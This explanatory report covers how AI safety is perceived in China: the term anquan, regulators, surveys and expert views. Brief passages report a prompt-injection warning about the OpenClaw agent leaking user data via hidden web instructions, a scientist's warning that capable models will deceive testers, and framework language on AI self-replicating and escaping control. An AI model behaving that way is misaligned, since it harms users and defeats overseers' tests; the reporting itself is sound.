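# How AI safety is perceived in China and the prospects for shared international safety standards

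## Background: the meaning of "AI safety" in Chinese, who shapes it, and what a shared standard is

AI safety in China is a field of research, regulation and diplomacy that deals with the harms artificial intelligence can cause, from writing that the Communist Party considers subversive to systems that people can no longer correct or switch off. China and the United States are the main developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, scientists and officials in both countries have discussed whether they could hold these models to common safety standards. Over the same period, the US government has used its control over key hardware to restrict China's access to the chips these models run on. The two countries also discuss safety in different languages, and Chinese and English divide the subject differently.

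### The word *anquan*

The Chinese term for AI safety is 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*). *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the AI systems themselves against attack. For example, a model that helps a novice make a pathogen is a safety failure, while the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) is a security failure. Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" where the context does not make clear which is meant.

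In political usage, *anquan* has a broader meaning. Jonna Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, adds "stable" to its meanings. *Security*, Hellström's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party language, explains that state security (国家安全, *guojia anquan*) means consolidating the Party's rule and protecting it from domestic and foreign threats, and that it includes economic and cultural security and social stability. A sentence about *anquan* can therefore concern an AI model that is out of control, a leaked database or a rumour about a leader, and the translator has to decide which meaning applies.

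The bilingual cover of China's main policy document on the subject, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), translates *anquan* in two ways. The word becomes "safety" in the title and, a line lower, the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the name of the issuing body, TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Chinese readers therefore see the same word twice, while English readers see a cybersecurity committee that has taken on a separate subject.

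A stock phrase from the same family of documents changes more in translation. In the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the aim is to "effectively prevent and defuse AI safety risks". In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI governance. *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), a notice of the article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, contains almost the same Chinese words (有效防范化解人工智能领域安全风险), but as part of a plan to modernise the national security system, where the natural translation is "security risks". An English reader would think TC260 was promising to work on accidents and uncontrolled machines, and Chen on spies and subversion.

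A pledge that 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024 shows why the meaning of *anquan* matters. Its Chinese name is 人工智能安全承诺, literally "AI *anquan* commitments", and its English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that researches Chinese media and propaganda, disagreed. He pointed out that ten of the 17 signatories had also helped to write a national *anquan* standard whose list of risks opens with violations of "core socialist values". This does not show that the companies were insincere about catastrophic risk, but it does show that readers cannot tell from the word *anquan* alone which tests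 the companies promised to run.

Word order can also differ between Chinese and English. The English name of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, puts "Safety" before "Development", while the Chinese name puts development first (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*).

### Four kinds of risk under one word

Chinese texts use *anquan* to cover four kinds of risk: content and political stability, cybersecurity and data, misuse for weapons or cyberattack, and loss of control. Official groupings divide the risks differently. TC260 sorts them by where they arise (in the technology, in its use, or in its wider effects on society), and Chen listed six risks, including the strain on existing law and the changing character of war.

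Chen put content and political stability first on his list. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, quotes him on "hostile forces" that use generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Companies face the most detailed tests on this kind of risk. The national standard that Colville objected to, in force since November 2025, requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and to refresh them monthly. In a note to its translation of the draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged that the standard deals mainly with content the Party finds objectionable. That content includes pornography, bullying and hate speech, which many Western companies also filter, and criticism of the Party's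 monopoly on power. Colville tested the effect by asking GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, about Taiwan's democratisation. The model answered that no such process existed.

Cybersecurity and data risks include poisoned training data, stolen weights and leaks of personal information. They easily overlap with political concerns, as Chinese agencies' *anquan* warnings about OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, showed in early 2026. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak its user's data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (the lobster is OpenClaw's nickname), which warned that the tool could spread misinformation.

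Misuse for weapons or cyberattack means that people use a working model to do harm. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng noted that a TC260 technical document from February 2024 already advised companies to watch for misuse in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. By 2026 cyberattack had become the most pressing concern of this kind. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Martin observes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

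Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the first explicit mention of this risk in a Chinese safety framework to September 2024, when TC260 wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for SCSP, Channing Lee asks whose control is meant. The question is pointed, since SCSP is an American policy group that works on technological competition with China, but Xi's phrase does fit a worry about either machines or the Party's authority over them.

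The four do not carry equal weight. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in China about loss of control and abuse of open-source models, while the Party continued to focus on content. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank that tests AI models, accepted in late 2025 that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The four differ most in what companies must do. Companies cannot legally release a model to the Chinese public if it fails on political content. When Ng spoke in 2024, official documents mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons misuse but set no concrete testing requirements for them.

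### Who shapes the discussion

Ng describes Chinese AI policy as a series of layers, from binding regulation down to voluntary standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and AI services, leads on binding regulation, with rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service must register it with the CAC and submit a safety self-assessment. Companies largely follow a document from TC260 for this assessment, so a formally voluntary document can determine what a company has to prove before launch.

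| Body | What it is | What power it has |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulator of online content and AI services | Writes binding rules and can keep a model off the Chinese market |
| TC260 | National committee for cybersecurity standards, working under CAC guidance | Writes frameworks and mostly voluntary standards, which gain force when CAC rules rely on them |
| CAICT | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tests the models of companies that sign up, and issues certificates |
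| Universities, above all Tsinghua | Scientists, policy scholars and lawyers | Advise leaders and draft model laws, without authority to impose anything |
| AI companies | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and others | Help to write standards, sign pledges, and choose what to test beyond the legal minimum |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing | Publishes research, tests frontier models and brings experts together; it can only persuade |

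According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not hurried to add binding law since its generative AI rules, and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that TC260 organised research institutes and companies to draft the latest framework under the CAC's guidance. In March 2026 TC260 also set up a working group solely for AI safety, which brings together standards writers with very different concerns. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which studies frontier risks, and his deputies come from CAICT, the cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security evaluation.

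CAICT has more technical reach than formal power. Jeffrey Ding recounts in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that in July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. CAICT keeps most of its reported results anonymous, so a buyer or foreign regulator can learn from them that some Chinese models have weak safeguards but often can't tell which ones.

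Observers disagree about how much scholars influence policy. Singer and colleagues call academics the main conduits for policy ideas in China's system, and two groups of legal scholars whose draft AI laws circulate widely both gave new attention to extreme risks in 2026. Geopolitechs describes intense academic debate with limited effect on government action. The fate of the draft laws so far supports the second view, since the government announced plans for a national AI law in 2023 and by spring 2026 it was still unclear whether one would come. Concordia AI has a different kind of influence, helping Chinese and foreign experts understand each other. For example, Concordia AI's Ng belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report (Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues, 2026).

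The ministries behind all these bodies have other priorities. Lee describes the Ministry of State Security and the CAC as favouring control, and the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, as favouring speed. The industry ministry and the Commission are carrying out a plan to raise the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The division is rough, since the industry ministry co-signed the rules on labelling AI content, but it helps explain why specialists in frontier risk, who belong to neither camp, have less authority than either.

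### Compute governance and export controls

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is the easiest of AI's three main inputs (data, algorithms and compute) to govern, for four reasons.

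- It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to deliver, whereas anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it.
- It is countable. Regulators can state a limit in chips or in calculations. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
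- Few firms make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

The main weakness of the idea is that compute measures the effort that goes into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download and modify it, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did. Sastry and colleagues also warned that careless compute governance could harm privacy and concentrate power.

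Export controls are a state's legal limits on selling or supplying goods, software or services abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most advanced AI chips from China on national security grounds. Some Americans came to defend these rules as a safety measure because they apply to the same few suppliers that compute governance would depend on. Chinese officials came to regard the security justification as a pretext.

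That view now appears in China's own lists of risks. Chen's fourth risk, in the text reprinted in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), is that certain countries use blacklists and technology controls "in the name of" national security to hold others back. TC260's Framework 3.0 likewise lists export controls as a threat to the supply of chips, software and services, in the same passage as faults and back doors in hardware. An American official who proposes chip limits to make AI safer is therefore proposing what Chinese documents classify as an *anquan* risk. In Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati observes that once the controls began, more Chinese commentators described American leadership in AI as a tool of hegemony. China restricts exports too, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on new Chinese controls on AI in October 2026.

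### What "shared international standard" can mean

Officials and researchers use the phrase for at least six arrangements, listed below from weakest to strongest by how much freedom of action a government typically gives up. Governments need not adopt them in this order.

1. Common vocabulary. Governments use the same terms for the same dangers. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the statement of the first AI Safety Summit, which supports continued research on frontier AI safety. Signing it obliged nobody to test a model or hold one back.

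2. Common tests. Developers or institutes run the same procedures and get comparable results. There is some precedent among companies: in 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental body, issued a standard for testing the security of language models that employees of China's Ant Group mostly wrote. Contributors and reviewers across that standard and a companion one included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US standards institute. A common test produces a score and leaves open which score is too dangerous.

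3. Common risk thresholds. The parties agree on the result at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Premier Li Qiang spoke in January 2024 of "red lines" that AI must not cross, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since built yellow and red lines into a risk framework of its own. A red line in a speech becomes a threshold only when someone ties it to a measurement.

4. Mutual recognition. One country accepts safety tests carried out in another, as aviation regulators do with many aircraft certificates. Zhou Bowen suggested exploring this for AI at his working group's first meeting in March 2026. Each side would have to trust the other's laboratories, and both would have to want the same thing tested. A Chinese certificate that a model is *anquan* may attest largely to how it handles political questions, which is of no use to an American regulator worried about biological weapons.

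5. Incident notification. A government undertakes to tell others when an AI system escapes control or causes serious harm. The model is the 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, under which states must report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. In September 2026 the White House announced a US–China communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence". A channel gives officials a way to call, which is less than a duty to do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies the practical obstacle: unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, the leaders' blessing yields "a channel rather than a process".

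6. Binding treaty. States accept obligations under international law, preferably with some means of checking that the others comply. Advocates of compute governance see a use for chips here, since inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can examine an algorithm. Much would depend on the content. A treaty that merely repeated the Bletchley Declaration would restrain developers less than a strict threshold that both countries observed voluntarily.

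## What surveys show about Chinese public opinion on AI risk

Most survey respondents in China expect AI to do more good than harm, and most also want the government to regulate it. There is much less evidence about their views on loss of control, human extinction or a pause in development, and it comes mainly from 2023 and 2024. Although Chinese citizens do not vote on AI policy, the polls matter politically because state media cite them as evidence that the public is content, and foreign writers as evidence that China is not worried.

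### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 2024

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked the most detailed questions about extreme risk. They surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They collected the responses in April 2024 through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums that only current students can use, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published the results.

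| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will develop safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |
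| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Corvino and Li were struck that the students were so optimistic about AI and still so strongly in favour of regulating it. They write that in other countries, people who are optimistic about AI usually want less regulation.

Few students expected AI to cause human extinction. They ranked misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what people intended) last among the possible causes, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. US adults also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. But when the students were asked which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (27%) and ahead of misinformation and inequality.

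The answer on cooperation is the most relevant to shared standards and the hardest to interpret. Six in ten students doubted that AI would develop safely unless China and the United States worked together. The question did not specify what the two countries would do, so students who wanted joint safety tests could have given the same answer as those who wanted Washington to lift its chip controls.

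### How large is the gap with American opinion?

In a survey by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research group run by the scientist Zeng Yi, Chinese respondents were much more willing to accept rules for AI than a pause in its development. The survey asked whether people agreed with a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It found that 27.4% supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and another 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models. By contrast, 90.81% said that every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework.

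| Survey | Respondents | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | The open letter's pause, which "some" technology leaders had signed | 51% | 25% |
| Center for Long-term AI, 2023 | People in China | Pause on systems beyond GPT-4 | 27.4% | – |
| Center for Long-term AI, 2023 | People in China | Pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | – |
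| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Elite Chinese students | Worldwide pause on large-scale systems | 35% | 43% |

Support for a pause was 51% among Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll and 27.4% among Chinese respondents, a gap of nearly 24 points. Some of that gap probably comes from the answer options. The Center for Long-term AI offered two kinds of pause, which may have split supporters between them. If respondents could choose only one, about 33% of Chinese respondents supported some kind of pause, and the gap falls to 18 points. The students' 35% is close to this combined figure.

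Wording could account for more. Rethink Priorities told its respondents about the open letter and the technology leaders who had signed it, while the question Corvino and Li put to students mentioned neither. Two American polls about the letter show how much such details might matter. YouGov's figures were 7 to 10 points higher than those from Rethink Priorities. One known difference is that Rethink Priorities changed "more than 1,000" signatories to "some", but the polls also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. If wording lowered Chinese support by as much, 8 to 11 points of the original 24 would remain.

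The difference in opposition is harder to explain away. Among the students, 43% opposed a pause, compared with 25% of US adults. That gap is 18 points, while the two American polls differed by only 2 to 6. The undecided shares were similar, at 21% of students and about 24% of Americans, so the students were not simply choosing a neutral answer more often. Part of the difference is therefore probably real, at least between these two groups.

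The gap between the Chinese students and the American respondents may not reflect a difference between the two countries. The students were young, highly educated and about 60% male, and many of them could expect to benefit from an AI boom. Men were more likely than women to expect more good than harm from AI (82.9% against 75.8%), but a sample with equal numbers of each would lower the overall figure by less than one point. Age, education and career prospects could matter more, and none of these surveys asked students at comparable American universities the same question. Corvino and Li also conducted their survey about a year after the American polls.

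On the question where the wording matched most closely, however, the Chinese sample was more worried than the US one. Corvino and Li used Rethink Priorities' exact wording to ask how much people worry about AI in their daily lives. Among US adults, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the Chinese students.

The results on regulation are another reason to be careful when comparing single figures. Support was 85% among the students, but it varied widely across polls of US adults. One poll found that 82% supported government regulation of AI, and another found 70%. Only 55% did in a third poll, in which Monmouth University described a new federal agency that would work like the US drug regulator. The 27-point difference between the highest and lowest American figures is larger than the gap over a pause.

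### International polls in 2025 and 2026

The newest figures come from international polls, which are larger and more regular but mostly cover everyday products. In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents told the polling company Ipsos that the benefits of AI products outweighed their drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, records a nine-point rise in China by 2025, to about 87%.

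Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, but 79% said they used AI tools despite not always trusting them. That 79% was the highest share in any of the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos surveyed, ahead of Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (72%).

KPMG and the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) also shows both worry and optimism among Chinese respondents. Only 10% believed that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes and 51% had experienced or seen some. So at least 57% were concerned but did not believe that the risks outweighed the benefits. The most common problem was inaccurate output, which 62% reported.

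In the same survey, 63% of Chinese respondents said AI needed regulation and 69% said current safeguards were sufficient, so at least 32% held both views. Their support for regulation may be approval of the rules China already has rather than a demand for stricter ones. Only 49% of respondents knew of any AI rules or policies in their country. A much larger share, 86%, wanted laws and other measures against misinformation made with AI.

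Figures for Chinese trust in AI vary widely with the question asked. In a poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and 39% in Germany (*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows*, November 2025). In the KPMG and Melbourne survey of the same year, 68% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust it. Both figures are majorities, but they differ by 19 points, so neither is a definitive measure of Chinese trust.

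State media have taken up the optimistic results. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites an unnamed survey in which 69% of Chinese people saw more benefit than risk. The state news agency suggests that this optimism comes from practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab starts from the striking contrast between Chinese and American polls and questions whether the Chinese public is as comfortable with AI as it appears.

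A simpler reason for caution is that Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence". A person can find a translation app useful and still fear a system that nobody can switch off. By contrast, a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, did ask about loss of control, and 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to it, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI warned that over two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and that The Paper had not defined "loss of control". Respondents could equally have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence or a government that fails to keep up with online scams.

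### Samples, caution and translation

Concordia AI concluded in 2024 that none of the polls on AI in China had a fully representative sample, and international surveys have not solved the problem. The KPMG and Melbourne researchers surveyed people online, and Stanford HAI notes that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. Differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, so the sample alone probably does not explain Chinese optimism. But the adjustment cannot show what people who are rarely online think, and they may have benefited less from the convenience that makes AI popular in the cities.

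Political caution may also affect the answers. Students did not have to give their names, but they did have to give a WeChat ID to be paid, and some may have given answers they thought acceptable, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. Corvino and Li think this is most likely for the questions on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States, because majorities on both agreed with the government's position. But they point out that support for regulation is also high in the United States. The students were not guarded about everything, since they named surveillance as their top concern even though the state is the main operator of surveillance systems in China.

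Limits on public criticism help show which survey answers might feel risky. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how Shanghai police broke up Halloween crowds that included people in costumes mocking state policies, including surveillance. The following year, the authorities confined the festivities to designated places. People can complain publicly about job losses and scams, especially if they present the complaint as a matter of responsible governance. A survey respondent can therefore say at little risk that AI threatens jobs, but saying that the state misuses AI is riskier. This would make polls more reliable on job losses than on state misuse of AI.

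It is also harder to find out whether Chinese people trust their government to handle AI than whether they like the technology. Stanford HAI's chart of trust in governments to regulate AI covers 30 countries, but not China. Trust ranges from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. Stanford HAI does print other Chinese results from 2025, but it got them directly from Ipsos, and they may not appear in Ipsos's published reports.

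A better sample would not resolve the ambiguity of *anquan*, which is so broad a word that a respondent who supports mandatory AI *anquan* rules may want protection from data leaks, fraud, political rumours or uncontrollable machines. The 90.81% support that the Center for Long-term AI found for an ethics, safety and governance framework could include all of these people. Pollsters could separate them by naming the harm in each question, as Corvino and Li did when they asked students to rank particular risks. Corvino and Li also could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the more familiar Chinese term for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能).

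### The missing questions: export controls and foreign motives

None of these AI surveys asks Chinese respondents about US export controls, or whether they think foreign governments and companies promote AI safety to hold China back. There is no Chinese counterpart to an October 2023 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, in which 71% of US adults said they disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

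The nearest substitute is a survey of 2,506 mainland adults about relations with the United States, conducted between late October 2025 and early January 2026. Unlike those of most of the AI polls, its sample was representative by age, gender and geography. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the public are "ready to deal but not back down". This suggests that many people would accept an agreement with Washington but resent one reached under pressure. The survey does not show whether they connect the trade war with AI safety.

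Claims that the public suspects foreign motives therefore rest on journalism and on statements by officials and commentators. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo carried by The Straits Times, describes warnings of an AI apocalypse as remote and distinctly Western to many in China. Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it off, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. Confidence in such a response would explain low concern about loss of control, even without any suspicion of the United States. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a survey with separate questions about each.

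Western warnings about AI can find a serious audience in China, at least among readers of the technology press. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that the influential WeChat account AI Era summarized the essay faithfully and earnestly for its readers a day later. People who follow such an account are likely to be more interested in AI than the average citizen, so their reaction cannot be taken to represent public opinion.

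### The OpenClaw warnings of March 2026

Official warnings reached a wider audience in the spring of 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly in China. Such agents carry out tasks for users, which gives them access to files and accounts that a chatbot would not normally have. According to AI Safety in China, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first alert on 5 February, about "relatively high security risks" in some versions.

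In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, published a more detailed warning. Besides hidden instructions on web pages, it covered malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and the possibility that the agent would misunderstand what its user wanted. Such a misunderstanding is a small, everyday case of misalignment, which the students had ranked low as a cause of extinction. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the warning more than 100,000 times. After the Ministry of State Security issued its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later, the phrase passed one million views on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a popular social network.

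These numbers measure attention. One person can view a post several times, and people who forward an article may not follow its advice. Workplace habits suggest that it will be hard to get people to follow it. In the 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 78% of Chinese employees said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. None of the polls described here measured whether OpenClaw users changed their settings or removed the program after the warnings.

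The episode nevertheless shows that safety warnings can spread widely in a country where polls find great enthusiasm for AI. The warnings concerned a tool that people were already using, and they came from Chinese agencies, so the public didn't have to judge whether an American rival was exaggerating the danger. CNCERT later wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a practice guide covering the agent's use from installation to removal.

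## How Chinese scientists and policy experts describe the danger

Chinese experts disagree about how seriously to take the most extreme dangers of AI. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists warn that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Others acknowledge the risk but argue mainly that safety research should keep pace with capability. Still others give priority to everyday harms or to the danger of falling behind the United States. These positions overlap. In July 2025, two staff members of the think tank CAICT signed a warning that future AI might escape control, four months before CAICT published its medium-to-low ranking of that risk.

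Experts may also mean different things by "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two situations: a machine stops following rules or human wishes, or people can no longer manage the machine. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can still switch it off.

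### Warnings of extinction and loss of control

Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is most concerned about deception. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes his warning from June 2025: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Deception matters more than most other faults because developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests, and a model that can deceive its testers can pass them. According to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao expects AI to improve lives worldwide if governments handle safety well. But he also points to experts who think humans will struggle to control AI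 once it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people at most intellectual work.

Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people had not given superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a 2024 interview, he said that such a system would see humans as humans see ants. People rarely hate ants but also rarely change their plans for them, so by his argument a superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would have plans of its own, which nobody can yet show. Zeng puts the burden of proof on developers. On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough.

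Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has signed several of the same warnings and emphasizes funding and engineering more. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records his call in October 2023 for governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier safety research. In a joint statement that month, he and the other signatories asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

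Zhang Bo (张钹), who helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, said in 2022 that people had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese AI. He meant that engineers cannot reliably predict or explain what neural networks do, and his main examples of harm were bias and deepfake fraud. He also sees a lasting conflict between intelligence and obedience, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress these problems.

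### Safety in step with capability

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law" in a 2024 speech. It holds that developers should match each gain in capability with an equal gain in safety, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Zhou complains that safety is improving much more slowly than capability. According to Logogram, he gave the speech soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures.

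The image is easy to remember but hard to apply, because safety and capability have no common unit. Anyone who rescales one axis changes the angle, so the 45-degree line cannot tell a developer when to stop. Besides the yellow and red lines in its risk framework, Zhou's laboratory has tried to make the idea more concrete with a "causal ladder" of safety methods, which has three rungs:

- "Approximate alignment" covers basic training that makes a model behave roughly as its developers want.
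- "Intervenable" methods let people inspect a system and correct it.
- "Reflectable" methods have the system examine its own actions and its understanding of human values.

Logogram's author thinks the ladder is closer to a list of research areas than a plan. Some entries, such as understanding a model's internal mechanisms, are goals no laboratory has reached. The author is also unconvinced by SafeWork-R1, because its training resembles the standard process for frontier models. The laboratory presents the model as a step from making AI safe to making safe AI. But the author credits Zhou with supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China.

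Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, has moved towards a similar view. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In 2025 he said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and that blunting the spear would be a mistake. He has also called for investing as much in managing risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. BAAI has not produced much safety research.

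Xue Lan (薛澜), a public policy specialist and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, thinks institutions are falling behind the technology. At the Sanders panel, he said the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

### Falling behind as the greater danger

Some scholars see other countries' AI as the main threat. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, whose article Arcesati and Creemers discuss, feared that ChatGPT would let Western countries sway Chinese public opinion and collect sensitive government data. They also expected generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots", with China at risk of becoming one of the have-nots. They recommended that China share models, training data and infrastructure with other countries to counter an American-led technology alliance. On this view, a long pause would itself be dangerous because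 it would preserve the American lead.

Indifference to AGI is more common than opposition to safety work. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community thinks less about when AGI will arrive and more about useful applications. Someone who does not expect AGI soon can reasonably spend a safety budget on preventing fraud and faulty medical advice.

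### How CAICT ranks the risks

CAICT set out the argument for giving loss of control a lower priority in a report published on 24 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the report compares risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already present in current systems | None named |
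| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited | – | Often at proof-of-concept stage | Experimental uses, or threats with a narrow reach |

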